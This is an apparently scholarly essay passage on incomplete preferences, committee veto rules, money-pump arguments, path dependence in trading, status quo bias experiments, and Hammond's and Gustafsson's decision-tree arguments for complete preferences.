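The same habit of staying put at every gap protects an agent when the offers run the other way. The owner of the Fabergé egg, who lost a dollar by swapping on a whim, would have kept the dollar by staying put. But if that owner starts with only the egg, and can swap it for the album and then the album for the egg with a dollar, staying put misses the chance to gain a dollar. An owner who always swaps at a gap would gain the dollar in this case but lose one in the first, so avoiding both the loss and the missed gain takes some knowledge of which offers are coming.

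The two swaps also test for gaps in an agent's preferences. In one, the agent has A and is offered B. In the other, on a separate occasion, it has B and is offered A+. An agent with a utility function $u$ must accept at least one of these swaps, because if it refuses B, then $u(B) \le u(A) < u(A^+)$, so it would give up B for A+. An agent that refuses both must have either a gap or a cycle in its preferences.

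A group can miss gains of any size in this way. Suppose one offer would give David $1,000 and take $1 from John, and the next would take $1 from David and give John $1,000. John vetoes the first and David vetoes the second, so each misses the $999 he would have gained if both offers had been accepted.

### How side payments help

Members who can compensate each other avoid many of these losses. Suppose Alice and Bob each own some peppers and mushrooms and would like more of both. A trader offers to take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and Alice vetoes this. The trader then offers to give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, and Bob vetoes that. If they had accepted both offers, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have had the same goods as before. Alice could then have given Bob one pepper, so that each ended up with one more than they started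 with.

Alice and Bob can gain even if they consider the offers separately. Suppose a mushroom is worth $p$ peppers to each of them, as it would be if they had already made every trade with each other that helped both. The offers are small compared with what they own, so the one that costs Alice a pepper is worth $2p - 1$ peppers to the pair, and the one that costs Bob two mushrooms is worth $3 - 2p$. These add up to 2 whatever $p$ is, so at least one offer is always worth taking, and both are if $p$ is between 0.5 and 1.5. When an offer is worth taking, whoever gains from it can compensate the other and still come out ahead. Alice and Bob refuse both offers only because they vote on each one as it stands, without compensation.

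David and John could do the same if they had separate money and their utilities were dollar amounts. Switching from mushroom to anchovy is worth $2 to David and costs John $1, so David could pay John $1.50 to agree. Switching from anchovy to pepperoni costs David $1 and is worth $2 to John, so John could pay the $1.50 back. Each friend gains 50 cents from each swap, and they end up with a pepperoni pizza and the money they started with.

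### Six orders and two pizzas

The friends would also have got their pepperoni pizza if the trader had offered it for mushroom directly. In *Why Not Subagents?*, offers take this more generous form, with a new pizza in exchange for whatever the friends currently have. No offer is then useless, but the order of the offers still matters. Suppose the friends start with cheese, and a trader offers them mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni once each:

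| Order of offers | After one offer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni | Mushroom | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| Mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
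| Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |

If anchovy is offered first, both friends accept it because they prefer it to cheese. David then vetoes the other two offers, so they keep it. In the other four sequences, they already have mushroom or pepperoni when anchovy is offered, so John vetoes it, and they end up with pepperoni. The final pizza therefore depends on the order of the same three offers, which is called path dependence.

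The friends never end up with mushroom because it is dominated, meaning that another option on the menu is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. If every option comes up once against whatever the group then has, the group can't finish with a dominated option. Suppose it finished with X even though Y dominates X. If the group accepted Y when it came up, later trades couldn't have made anyone worse off than with Y, so the group couldn't have ended up with X, which is worse than Y for at least one member. If the group refused Y, it held some option Z at the time, possibly X itself. Later trades made nobody worse off, so X is at least as good as Z for every member. But then Y would also dominate Z, and the group would have accepted Y.

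Whoever decides the order can pick any undominated option that improves on the starting point by offering it first. If the friends start with cheese, that person can pick anchovy or pepperoni. Only pepperoni is possible if they start with mushroom, so the order gives nobody any power. The order also doesn't matter if sausage is on the menu, because both friends like it best and will take it whenever it is offered.

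Control over the order of offers never leaves anyone worse off than at the start, but it can be worth a lot. A pizzeria that earns more on anchovy only has to mention it first. Someone who controls the order could also sell that control to the friends. If utilities are measured in dollars, David would pay up to $1 for anchovy to come before pepperoni, and John would pay up to $2 for the reverse, so John can outbid David by paying slightly more than $1. He would have gotten the same result for free if pepperoni had come first anyway.

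A committee could take this power away from the trader by looking at all the options before voting. But if someone offers friends who have cheese both anchovy and pepperoni at the same time, the veto rule permits either swap. The friends still need some way to choose, such as a coin toss or a bargain.

### Trading one step at a time

Economists have long studied a version of the veto rule as a theory of how markets settle. *Stability of a Competitive Economy* (Negishi, 1962) describes this version, called the Edgeworth process, in which people trade if and only if at least one of them gains and nobody loses. They trade at current prices, so everyone gives up goods worth as much as those they receive, and prices change as trading goes on. With two people and two goods, every such process ends on the contract curve, the set of allocations where neither person can gain without the other losing.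 Much as a committee can't go in circles, trading can't go on forever, because trades only raise utilities and a fixed stock of goods limits how far they can rise.

The contract curve usually has many points, and voluntary trade doesn't determine which one people reach. Suppose Alice has nine apples and one loaf of bread, Bob has one apple and nine loaves, and each person's utility is their number of apples times their number of loaves. Both start with a utility of 9. If Alice first gives three apples for one loaf, her utility rises to 12 and Bob's to 32. If she then gives two apples for two loaves, she finishes with four of each and Bob with six. But if she had first given one apple for three loaves, the same two-for-two trade would have left her with six of each and Bob with four.

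Alice and Bob both gain at every step on either route, and both routes end where no further trade would help them both. Who ends up richer depends on the terms of the early trades, which can leave Alice with anything from three to seven of each good. If she ends with three, her utility is the same as when she started, and if she ends with seven, Bob's utility is the same as when he started.

*Classical thermodynamics and economic general equilibrium theory* (Smith and Foley, 2008) identifies a special case in which the route matters less. If one good, such as money, has the same constant value to everyone however much they have, and their tastes for the other goods are smooth and well behaved, then every end point has the same prices and the same allocation of those other goods. Only the division of the money depends on the route. The total gain from trade is also a fixed sum of money, so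 each dollar of it that the members realize by trading among themselves leaves one dollar less for a middleman to take.

Without this special condition, prices and goods can also depend on the route. In a later paper, Foley contrasts this with the standard theory of competitive markets, which assumes that all trade happens at the final prices. Under that assumption, people with the same tastes and initial goods do equally well. When people have to discover prices by trading, some may do better than others who started with the same tastes and goods, and tastes and initial holdings alone no longer determine where the economy ends up. The wealth that people gain or lose along the way becomes a hidden part of the market's state.

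### When trading in pairs gets stuck

The Edgeworth process assumes that people find the trades that would help them. Fisher considers this one of its weaknesses in *The Stability of General Equilibrium* (1975), because the only helpful trade might be a complicated swap among millions of people. He reports an unpublished result by David Schmeidler that if any helpful trade exists, there is one that involves no more people than there are goods. But that may still be a huge number, especially if bread today and bread next year count as different goods.

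Even three people can get stuck if they trade only in pairs. Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, give an example that works like this:

| Trader | Has one each of | Value of an apple | Value of a loaf | Value of a carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Apple, loaf | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | Loaf, carrot | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | Apple, carrot | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ann wants Cara's apple, but Cara would give it up only for a carrot, and Ann has none. Ben wants Ann's loaf but has no apple to offer her, and Cara wants Ben's carrot but has no loaf. No pair can make a trade that helps one of them without hurting the other. Yet if Ann gives Ben her loaf, Ben gives Cara his carrot and Cara gives Ann her apple, everyone's utility rises from 3 to 4.

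Money makes these gains reachable through trades in pairs. If everyone also has a few dollars, and utilities are in dollars, Ann can sell her loaf to Ben for $1.50, Ben can sell his carrot to Cara for $1.50, and Cara can sell her apple to Ann for $1.50. Each sale helps both sides, and everyone ends up with as much money as they started with. Allan Feldman proved a general version of this result. As Goldman and Starr present it, trading in pairs is enough to exhaust the gains from trade if there is some good that everyone has and values, given some technical conditions on preferences. Trout Rader proved that trading in pairs is also enough if one trader has some of every good and can act as a middleman for everyone else. Goldman and Starr extend both results to trades among larger groups. For example, if only one person lacks money, trades among two or three people are enough.

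These theorems identify where trading can stop, but they don't show that it gets there. *Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics with Decentralized Exchange* (Ghosal and Porter, 2010) studies a process in which random pairs meet, one person proposes a random trade that would benefit the proposer, and the other accepts unless it would make them worse off. With probability 1, the process approaches allocations that no pair can improve on. In simulations with up to 100 traders, the remaining gap in total utility shrank roughly exponentially, and adding traders or goods made little difference. But convergence requires people to keep making acceptable proposals. If the chance of an acceptable proposal halves every round, there is a positive probability that no trade ever happens.

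Ghosal and Porter also let traders occasionally accept a loss. In one simulated economy where nobody had been able to trade, these mistakes got trading started. More frequent mistakes brought faster early gains but slightly lower utility in the long run. A committee could also escape from a bad position by letting its members occasionally accept a loss, but it would give up the guarantee that nobody ends up worse off.

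### Is path dependence a defect?

Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* treats path dependence as a normal feature of systems that survive competition, because evolution and markets weed out systems that others can drain but usually don't select against path dependence itself. Axtell's *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005) gives economists a reason to agree. Calculating market-clearing prices centrally can take so much computation that it is implausible as an account of real markets. Trading in small, temporary groups is more realistic, and it always settles down, but where it settles depends on the path the trading takes.

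*Why Not Subagents?* credits the AI alignment researcher Nate Soares with the objection that members who value the gains they are missing will find ways to get them. He argued that the participants in a market would make contracts with each other until the market had complete preferences. On this view, if a group still misses sure gains, its members haven't finished bargaining.

The pizza examples suggest that path dependence and missed gains need separate answers. The friends miss a gain if they keep mushroom when both prefer pepperoni. They miss no gain by getting anchovy under some orders of offers and pepperoni under others, because neither pizza is better for both. If all six orders are equally likely, each friend's average utility is 7/3, and no other mixture of the two pizzas would raise one friend's average without lowering the other's. A group that refuses every offer avoids path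 dependence but misses every gain.

Wentworth's point about competition is therefore more convincing for path dependence than for missed gains. A firm can do well even if its history determines which of two good strategies it follows, but a firm that turns down free improvements may lose to one that takes them. How quickly it loses depends on how often such improvements come along and how hard it is for its members to arrange the necessary payments. In some systems, such as a body whose organs compete for energy, the members can't negotiate side deals at all. It is harder to say how many gains remain out of reach for members who negotiate well.

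## Status quo bias as veto power

A person deciding alone can turn down swaps in both directions, just as David and John do with mushroom and anchovy. Someone who owns a mug may refuse to trade it for a pen, yet would have refused to trade the pen for the mug if they had owned the pen. Economists call this status quo bias and often treat it as a mistake, but the person may value the items in more than one way and swap only if none of these valuations ranks the new item lower.

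Suppose one inner evaluator values the mug at $3, as something to drink from, and another values it at $6, as a souvenir. Under the veto rule, the person will pay at most $3 for the mug, because any higher price is a loss by the lower valuation. Once they own it, they will sell it for no less than $6. A trader can't profit from this gap, because buying the mug for $6 and selling it back for $3 loses $3. Someone with the same two valuations who accepts any price in between is at risk. They might pay $5.50 for the mug and then sell it for $3.50, losing $2 to a trader each round.

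Michael Mandler points out in the *Introduction* to *Economics without Preferences* (2025) that this person needs to consult only the valuation that is most pessimistic about a change, which is $3 when buying and $6 when selling. They will seem to care more about losses than gains, even if losing things causes them no special pain.

Such gaps affect public policy too. Suppose a town's residents would pay $3 million to have a dirty lake cleaned, but would want $6 million to let a clean lake get dirty. If cleaning the lake or keeping it clean costs $4 million, they will oppose both cleaning a dirty lake and neglecting a clean one. According to Mandler, practically minded economists tend to use the smaller valuation, which biases their advice against public goods.

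### Inertia as a rule of choice

In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) made a similar rule part of a theory of choice under uncertainty. The theory's inertia assumption is that people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to their status quo. The inner evaluators have the same tastes but use different probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow. Its owner cares only about expected money but can't narrow the chance of rain beyond 30% to 60%. As with the mug, they would have paid at most $3 for the ticket but won't sell it for less than $6.

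*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a paper from Australia's central bank, explains that Bewley added inertia to stop people with incomplete preferences from making a series of inconsistent decisions. It also shows that a mixture of two gambles can be better than the status quo even if neither gamble is better alone. For example, someone like the ticket owner but without a ticket would refuse to pay $4.50 for that ticket. They would also refuse to pay $4.50 for one that pays $10 if it stays dry, since the chance of dry weather may be only 40%. Yet the two tickets together cost $9 and pay $10 in any weather, so someone who considers them one at a time misses a sure gain of $1.

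Inertia also doesn't tell people what to do when several alternatives are better than the status quo. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, fill this hole with a model that simplifies the axioms of their earlier *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005). When there are finitely many options, the person scores each option $y$ on several criteria, $u_1(y), \dots, u_k(y)$. With no status quo, they choose the option with the highest total score. With a status quo $x$, they first discard every option that scores lower than $x$ on any criterion. From a menu $S$, they therefore choose

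$$c(S,x)=\arg\max_{y\in S}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i(y)\quad\text{subject to } u_i(y)\ge u_i(x)\text{ for every } i.$$

This is the veto rule plus a way to choose among the options that nobody vetoes. If David and John have cheese and can swap it for anchovy or pepperoni, neither of them vetoes either swap, and they choose pepperoni because its total is 5 and anchovy's is 4. Like any committee that follows the veto rule, the person can't trade in a circle.

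Masatlioglu and Ok prove that a person's choices fit this model exactly when the choices meet three conditions. First, with any given status quo, the person chooses consistently from different menus. Second, if they would leave another status quo for an option, they would keep that option if they had started with it. Third, a status quo that they would always leave doesn't affect which of the other options they choose. (Someone with job offers in Boston and San Diego should not choose differently because the alternative is homelessness.) An observer can check these conditions from the person's choices alone. Masatlioglu and Ok report that between 75% and 85% of the subjects in an experiment met the third condition, depending on the treatment.

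Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, argues that keeping the status quo can serve people's interests. Behavioral economists usually assume that people's preferences change with what they own, but this leaves no fixed standard for judging whether a trade made someone better off. Fixed but incomplete preferences do provide a standard, and people who keep the status quo when they can't rank two options avoid ending up worse off by that standard. If that is why people hold on to what they have, there is no reason for the habit to fade.

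In the 2025 book, Mandler goes further and claims that people who accept every swap they prefer and refuse every swap between options they don't rank will never end up with something worse than another trading strategy could have reached. This claim is too strong, because David and John follow the same rule when they keep their mushroom pizza and miss out on the pepperoni.

### Telling a veto from its rivals

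The person might set prices of $3 and $6 without having inner vetoes. They might value the mug at $4.50 but find any trade $1.50 worth of trouble. They might be loss averse, so that gaining a mug is worth $3 to them but losing one feels twice as bad. Or they might misunderstand the task and bid low and ask high, as if haggling. Indifference is easier to rule out than these explanations, because we can add a cent to either side, as in the small-improvement test.

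Other offers can separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Least money they would choose over a mug if they owned neither | Would they swap their mug for an identical one plus a dime? | Does the price gap survive training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner vetoes | Anything from $3 to $6, perhaps after hesitating | Yes | Yes |
| Loss aversion | $3 | Yes | Yes |
| Switching costs | $4.50 | No | Yes, if trading is still as much trouble |
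| Misunderstanding | $4.50 | Yes | No |

Loss aversion is the hardest explanation to separate from vetoes, but Masatlioglu and Ok found a case where the two clearly differ. Suppose someone with nothing can have either a mug and $100 or just $103. In a standard model of loss aversion, gaining a mug adds 1 to an option's score, losing one subtracts 2, and gaining $m$ dollars adds $m^{0.8}$. The mug and $100 score about 40.81 and the $103 about 40.76, so the person takes the mug and $100. They are then offered $3 for the mug. Losing the mug subtracts 2 and gaining $3 adds $3^{0.8}$, or about 2.41, so they accept and end up with the $103 they had just turned down. Under the veto rule they would keep the mug, because they would switch only if the $103 were at least as good by every criterion and better by one, and in that case it would have had the higher total and they would have chosen it at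 the start.

Status quo bias also need not produce a gap between buying and selling prices. Masatlioglu and Ok show that under a weaker version of their second condition, someone can favor the status quo in general but still buy and sell a mug at the same price, or even show no gap for one mug and a gap for two. But this looser model no longer describes a fixed set of evaluators with vetoes.

Status quo bias can also be explained without either vetoes or mistakes. In *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, Nebel (2015) argues that a bias toward existing things of value can be rational. Someone with this bias might refuse to replace their mug with a slightly better one, even if every inner evaluator would approve the trade.

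### Experiments with mugs

Masatlioglu and Ok describe a simple test of status quo bias that Jack Knetsch ran in 1989. One group chose between two goods, and almost half took the first. Everyone in another group received the first good and could exchange it for the second, and about 90% kept it. So roughly four-fifths of the people who would otherwise have chosen the second good kept the first when they already owned it.

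In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported a market in which half of a class of 44 students received mugs and could sell them to the other half. If ownership didn't affect how much people valued a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Instead, students made between one and four trades in each of four rounds. The median owner wanted about $5.25, while the median buyer would pay only $2.25 to $2.75.

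Another of their experiments included "choosers", who owned no mug and could take either a mug or a sum of money. Choosers and owners faced the same two final outcomes, but the median owner wanted $7.12 to give up the mug, while the median chooser preferred the money once it reached $3.12. The median buyer would pay $2.87. Loss aversion explains why choosers' prices were so close to buyers', if people don't treat spending a few dollars as a painful loss. Inner vetoes are consistent with a chooser's price anywhere between the buyers' and owners' prices, so they don't predict this result.

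Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that such gaps come from misunderstanding. When they explained the pricing procedure carefully, gave people paid practice and kept their decisions anonymous, they found no significant gap between buying and selling prices for mugs. Masatlioglu and Ok also cite findings that the price gap, which economists call the endowment effect, disappears among people who trade repeatedly.

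These findings are a problem for Mandler's prediction that the habit should persist. Learning how a pricing procedure works doesn't make a mug's value as a cup equal to its value as a souvenir. Practice may have led people to settle on one number, or experienced traders may value goods only for resale, so that their inner evaluators agree. Neither explanation follows from the veto hypothesis.

### Experiments that let people say they don't know

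More direct evidence of gaps comes from experiments that don't force people to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank both the same or say they didn't know. An algorithm used their rankings to predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, and some participants received the predicted gamble as a bonus. The algorithm ignored "don't know" answers, so people had little reason to invent a preference.

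About 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but only about 3% of all comparisons received this answer. Participants seemed to distinguish it from indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to say they didn't know when the gambles had very different payoffs, and to report indifference when the gambles were more similar.

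Uncertainty about the odds, which causes the gaps in Bewley's theory, explained little of this. Among people who were sure of the probability of a verb, 36% still reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37% reported one. The gaps therefore seem to come mostly from people's tastes, such as how much risk they want to take. In a separate treatment with hidden payoffs and deliberately confusing gambles, 76% answered at least once that they didn't know.

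Nielsen and Rigotti also had the original participants make the same comparisons without the "same" and "don't know" options. In 14% of the cases where people had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. If every such reversal means that the person could not rank the two gambles, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

This figure is much weaker evidence than the 39%. Participants stated a strict preference in about 45 comparisons each, and a single reversal was enough to count. If people made independent random slips in 5% of those comparisons, about nine in ten would reverse at least once. Some participants were clearly careless or confused, because even when one gamble paid more in both cases, they failed to rank it higher 11% of the time. Better evidence is that people reversed most often on the comparisons that others said they couldn't make, with correlations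 of about 0.8 for both sets of gambles. But people may also make more mistakes when two gambles are almost equally good.

Other experiments look for gaps in people's preferences by observing what they do. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues let some subjects pay a small cost to put off choosing between real goods. Nielsen and Rigotti report that the goods were headsets and that 35% of subjects paid to delay. Their remaining choices were generally more consistent than those of people who had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behavior better than ordinary rational choice did. Loss aversion doesn't obviously explain why people would pay to delay a choice between two headsets they don't own. Gerasimou (2015) shows how one fixed, incomplete set of preferences can produce both such delay and status quo bias.

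*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) describes an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl in which people could choose a bet, a lottery with the same prizes, or a coin toss between the two. About half repeatedly chose the coin toss but sometimes refused to pay to keep it. Someone who liked randomizing for its own sake should have been willing to pay, but someone who couldn't rank the bet and the lottery might not be.

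The experiments support gaps more strongly than vetoes. Participants in the studies of gaps chose among things they didn't own, so they had no status quo to protect. The effects also differ in size. People reported gaps in 3% of comparisons between simple gambles, while in Knetsch's experiment most people who would have chosen the other good kept the one they had. Two different goods may be harder to compare than two sums of money, and people may be unaware of many of their gaps, but we can't infer from these numbers that vetoes cause most status quo bias.

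A better test would measure gaps and ownership effects in the same people. Karni and Vierø measure a person's gap for a bet as the range of sure payments the person can't rank against it. In their investment model, people with wider gaps hold their positions through larger price changes. An experimenter could measure the same range for a mug before randomly giving mugs to half the participants. If vetoes cause the difference between buying and selling prices, people who can't rank the mug against anything from $3 to $6 should buy at about $3 and sell at about $6, while people with a single value in mind should buy and sell at almost the same price. If loss aversion causes the difference, even people who know exactly what a mug is worth to them should ask for more once they own one.

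## The decision-tree argument for complete preferences

Experiments can show that people have preference gaps, but not whether having them is a mistake. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that rational agents have complete preferences. He started from how an agent should behave in decision trees, not from money pumps or even preferences. A decision tree is a diagram of successive choices and chance events, ending in outcomes.

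### Three premises about trees

Hammond considers a rule that lists the moves an agent may make at each choice in every decision tree. The rule must allow at least one move at each choice and can allow several. He makes three assumptions about the rule.

The first is consequentialism, which means that the outcomes the agent may end up with depend only on which outcomes it can reach, and not on the shape of the tree. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, illustrates a violation with an example from Savage. Someone buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference looks small next to the price of the car. But if they already had the car, they would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. The two possible outcomes are the same in both cases, so a consequentialist buyer would make the same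 decision in both.

The second assumption is consistency. At any point in a tree, the rule permits the same choices as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. The third is an unrestricted domain, which means the rule must cover every finite tree built from the outcomes in question, however unlikely the agent is to face it.

These assumptions cause trouble for an agent with preference gaps. Suppose an agent can't rank the wedding album against either the Fabergé egg or the egg plus a dollar, and may take either option whenever it can't rank two. If someone offers it the album, the egg, and the egg plus a dollar all at once, it may take the album or the egg plus a dollar, but not the egg alone, because it prefers the egg with the dollar.

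Now suppose the agent first chooses whether to take the egg with the dollar or go on. If it goes on, it chooses between the egg alone and the album. It can still reach the same three outcomes, so by consequentialism it may end up with the album, which it can only do by going on. At the second choice, consistency allows it to take whatever it could have taken if the egg alone and the album had been the only options from the start, and that includes the egg alone. So the agent may end up with the egg alone after all, which is a contradiction.

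Treating the three-way choice differently doesn't help. Each of the following trees leads to the same three outcomes, so the agent must be free to end up with the same ones in all of them:

| Take this now, or go on | Then choose between | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Egg with dollar | Egg alone and album | If the agent may end up with the album, it may also end up with the egg alone |
| Egg alone | Egg with dollar and album | If it may end up with the egg with the dollar, it may also end up with the album |
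| Album | Egg alone and egg with dollar | It may not end up with the egg alone |

If the rule allows the egg with the dollar, it must also allow the album, and if it allows the album, it must also allow the egg alone. The last tree rules that out, so the rule could not allow any option.

### What the theorem excludes

Completeness enters this argument almost by definition, rather than through the contradiction, which involves three options while completeness concerns only two at a time. Hammond counts an agent as weakly preferring X to Y if it may choose X when X and Y are the only options. Since the agent may always choose something, it weakly prefers at least one option in every pair. If it may choose either, he counts it as indifferent. No behavior could reveal a gap in its preferences under this definition, and Hammond describes completeness as an immediate implication of it. If the agent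 can refuse to choose, refusing counts as another option.

The substantive part of the theorem is transitivity. The definition counts every gap as indifference, so transitivity requires that adding a dollar to one option make the agent prefer it. But by the small-improvement test, a gap exists exactly when the extra dollar doesn't create a preference. The theorem therefore rules out an agent that feels free to take either option at every gap.

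But Hammond's theorem doesn't rule out gaps in preferences. Suppose David and John agree that David will decide whenever they disagree. Their behavior now follows David's ranking and satisfies all of Hammond's assumptions, although they still disagree about anchovy. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, presents a summary of Hammond's 1988 paper written by the AI model Claude Opus 5. Hammond called the summary very good. In the discussion below it, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the theorem concerns how we can represent an agent's behavior, whereas the question is whether we should have complete preferences when we compare our options. The summary was revised to make clear where completeness comes from, and Grilo agrees with the objection. Hammond, however, wrote in 2022 that his result excludes preferences that leave some outcomes incomparable. That is true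 of preferences as he defines them, but not of psychological preferences.

The same assumptions also lead to most of expected utility theory. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a choice between X and Y or to a fixed outcome Z. Consistency implies that an agent that reaches the choice will decide as if X and Y were the whole problem. Consequentialism requires the same result if the agent chooses before the toss, between a lottery over X and Z and a lottery over Y and Z. An agent that prefers X to Y must therefore prefer the lottery containing X. The same reasoning works for any odds, which gives the independence condition. If, in addition, small changes in the odds never abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable, the agent must maximize expected utility.

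Hammond's 2022 paper makes consistency harder to deny by letting the agent form a new plan at every choice and defining its behavior by the first move of whatever plan it has at the time. Behavior is then consistent by construction, even if the plans keep changing. The argument now depends on a requirement Hammond calls prerationality, which says that from every point in every tree, the agent's behavior must lead to exactly those outcomes that it would not regret choosing from everything still within reach. But an agent with gaps in its preferences can deny this just as it can deny consequentialism, for instance because it doesn't trust itself to pick the album later.

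### A pump aimed at gaps

Hammond's argument doesn't depend on anyone losing money. But if the agent already owns the egg and the dollar, the first tree in the table is the non-forcing money pump in which it can lose the dollar by swapping to the album and back. The philosopher Ruth Chang described a pump of this form in 1997. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls it the single-souring pump because the agent ends up with a slightly worse ("soured") version of what it had.

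The scheme is a poor way to make money, because the owner may keep the album after the first swap. The trader would then have given up an album for an egg and a dollar, which may not be a good deal.

Gustafsson uses it as a step toward a forcing pump. Suppose the owner makes both swaps, paying a dollar for an egg they could have kept for free. He argues that at least one of the two choices must have been irrational, because otherwise the owner would never have had a reason to stop. To identify which, he uses decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. At the second offer, the owner can reach the album or the egg alone, and prefers neither to the other. The second swap is therefore not irrational, so the first must be.

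In his later book, Gustafsson concludes that the first swap is irrational even for an owner who would then keep the album. More generally, he argues that an agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of that option and something the agent doesn't prefer to the worse version. His earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), took roughly the view that the first swap is irrational only if the owner goes on to make the second. He rejects that view in the book because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what happens afterwards.

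An owner who follows this precaution keeps the egg and the dollar, and the single-souring pump fails. But the precaution itself makes them vulnerable to another pump. Suppose the owner has the egg and some cash, and a dollar or two either way doesn't settle whether the egg or the album is better. A trader will make the following offers in order, and leave as soon as the owner accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
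2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The owner could keep the egg for free by refusing all four offers. But suppose they reason backwards from the last offer, which they might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could then leave them with the album and a dollar less, when they could have had the album for free, so under the precaution they accept the third offer. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and they might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost them $2 instead of $1, so under the precaution they pay the dollar.

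This pump is forcing. Gustafsson can make the payment large by adding rounds at the start, provided the gaps survive small changes in money. But by his count the argument needs ten assumptions. One is that a gap that survives a small loss on one side also survives a small loss on the other. Another is that preferences that force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

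A committee following the veto rule would refuse all four offers. It keeps what it has at every gap, so it knows it would refuse the last one and has no reason to pay the trader to go away. It doesn't have to remember earlier offers, because the veto rule depends only on what the committee has now.

Gustafsson considers a similar case, an agent that is certain how it will break ties. He answers that his argument for the precaution doesn't depend on what the agent believes, so certainty changes nothing. An agent could escape only if breaking its tie-breaking rule would itself be irrational, and he thinks separability rules this out. He may be right about rationality, but this seems a strange reason for a committee to pay a dollar. If its procedures require a unanimous vote for the fourth swap, and one member will certainly vote against it, the danger that the precaution guards against doesn't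 exist. Gustafsson might reply, as he does about agents that bind themselves to plans, that an agent unable to accept an offer faces a different tree, but then the trader can't put such a committee into the original tree.

### Which premise to give up

Hammond's consistency and Gustafsson's separability both require agents to ignore options they can no longer reach. Gustafsson defends this by comparing a lost option to a sunk cost. Once the owner has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, the lost option of keeping both gives them no reason to prefer the album to the egg alone. In an online exchange about a rule that would forbid the second swap, Gustafsson adds that the problem remains even if the agent remembers what it gave up, because nothing still available is better than the egg alone.

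The economist Mark Machina argued that lost options can matter. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child herself. After the coin comes up in Abigail's favor, the mother wants Abigail to have the treat, even though she would want to toss a coin if the decision were only starting now. Her preference depends on an earlier part of the decision tree.

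Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss and Abigail simply getting it are different outcomes. Once we describe the outcomes fully, the mother no longer violates separability. This reply seems right, but the egg owner could make a similar one. They could say that having the egg after giving away a dollar for nothing is worse than just having the egg, and that they therefore prefer the album at the second offer.

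To prevent this, Gustafsson needs a limit on which differences count. He treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and argues that it is rational to care about fairness but not to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. The limit also makes the argument less useful against someone who doesn't share his view of what people may care about. But without such a limit, any behavior could pass as consistent, because we could always describe the outcomes in more detail.

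The philosopher Edward McClennen instead defended resolute choice, in which agents stick to their plans even when they would have chosen differently without them. A resolute agent that goes on in the first tree to get the album will take the album, although it would be free to take the egg alone if it had faced only the second choice. It satisfies consequentialism in this tree but not consistency. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of resolute choice. Some require agents to act against their preferences, which Gustafsson considers irrational. In others, agents change their preferences, and he points out that if they need to do this to escape a pump, the original preferences still look defective.

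These objections are strong when an agent's preferences are cyclic, but much weaker when they have gaps. An agent with gaps can follow its plan unless it prefers to abandon it, a milder policy that Gustafsson traces to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. An egg owner who planned to refuse all four offers would then refuse the fourth without going against any preference. Gustafsson objects that the owner no longer has a reason to stick to the plan. They ruled out paying a dollar for the album only because they could have had it for free, and by the fourth offer they can't.

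Even if this is right, it shows only that abandoning the plan would be rationally permissible, not that sticking to it would be irrational. If both are permissible, a designer can make the agent stick to its plans, and it will never have to act against its preferences. Gustafsson also points out that avoiding money pumps can't be the whole case for such a policy, because complete preferences avoid them too. But then it can't be the whole case for complete preferences either, and the argument depends on whether rationality requires separability.

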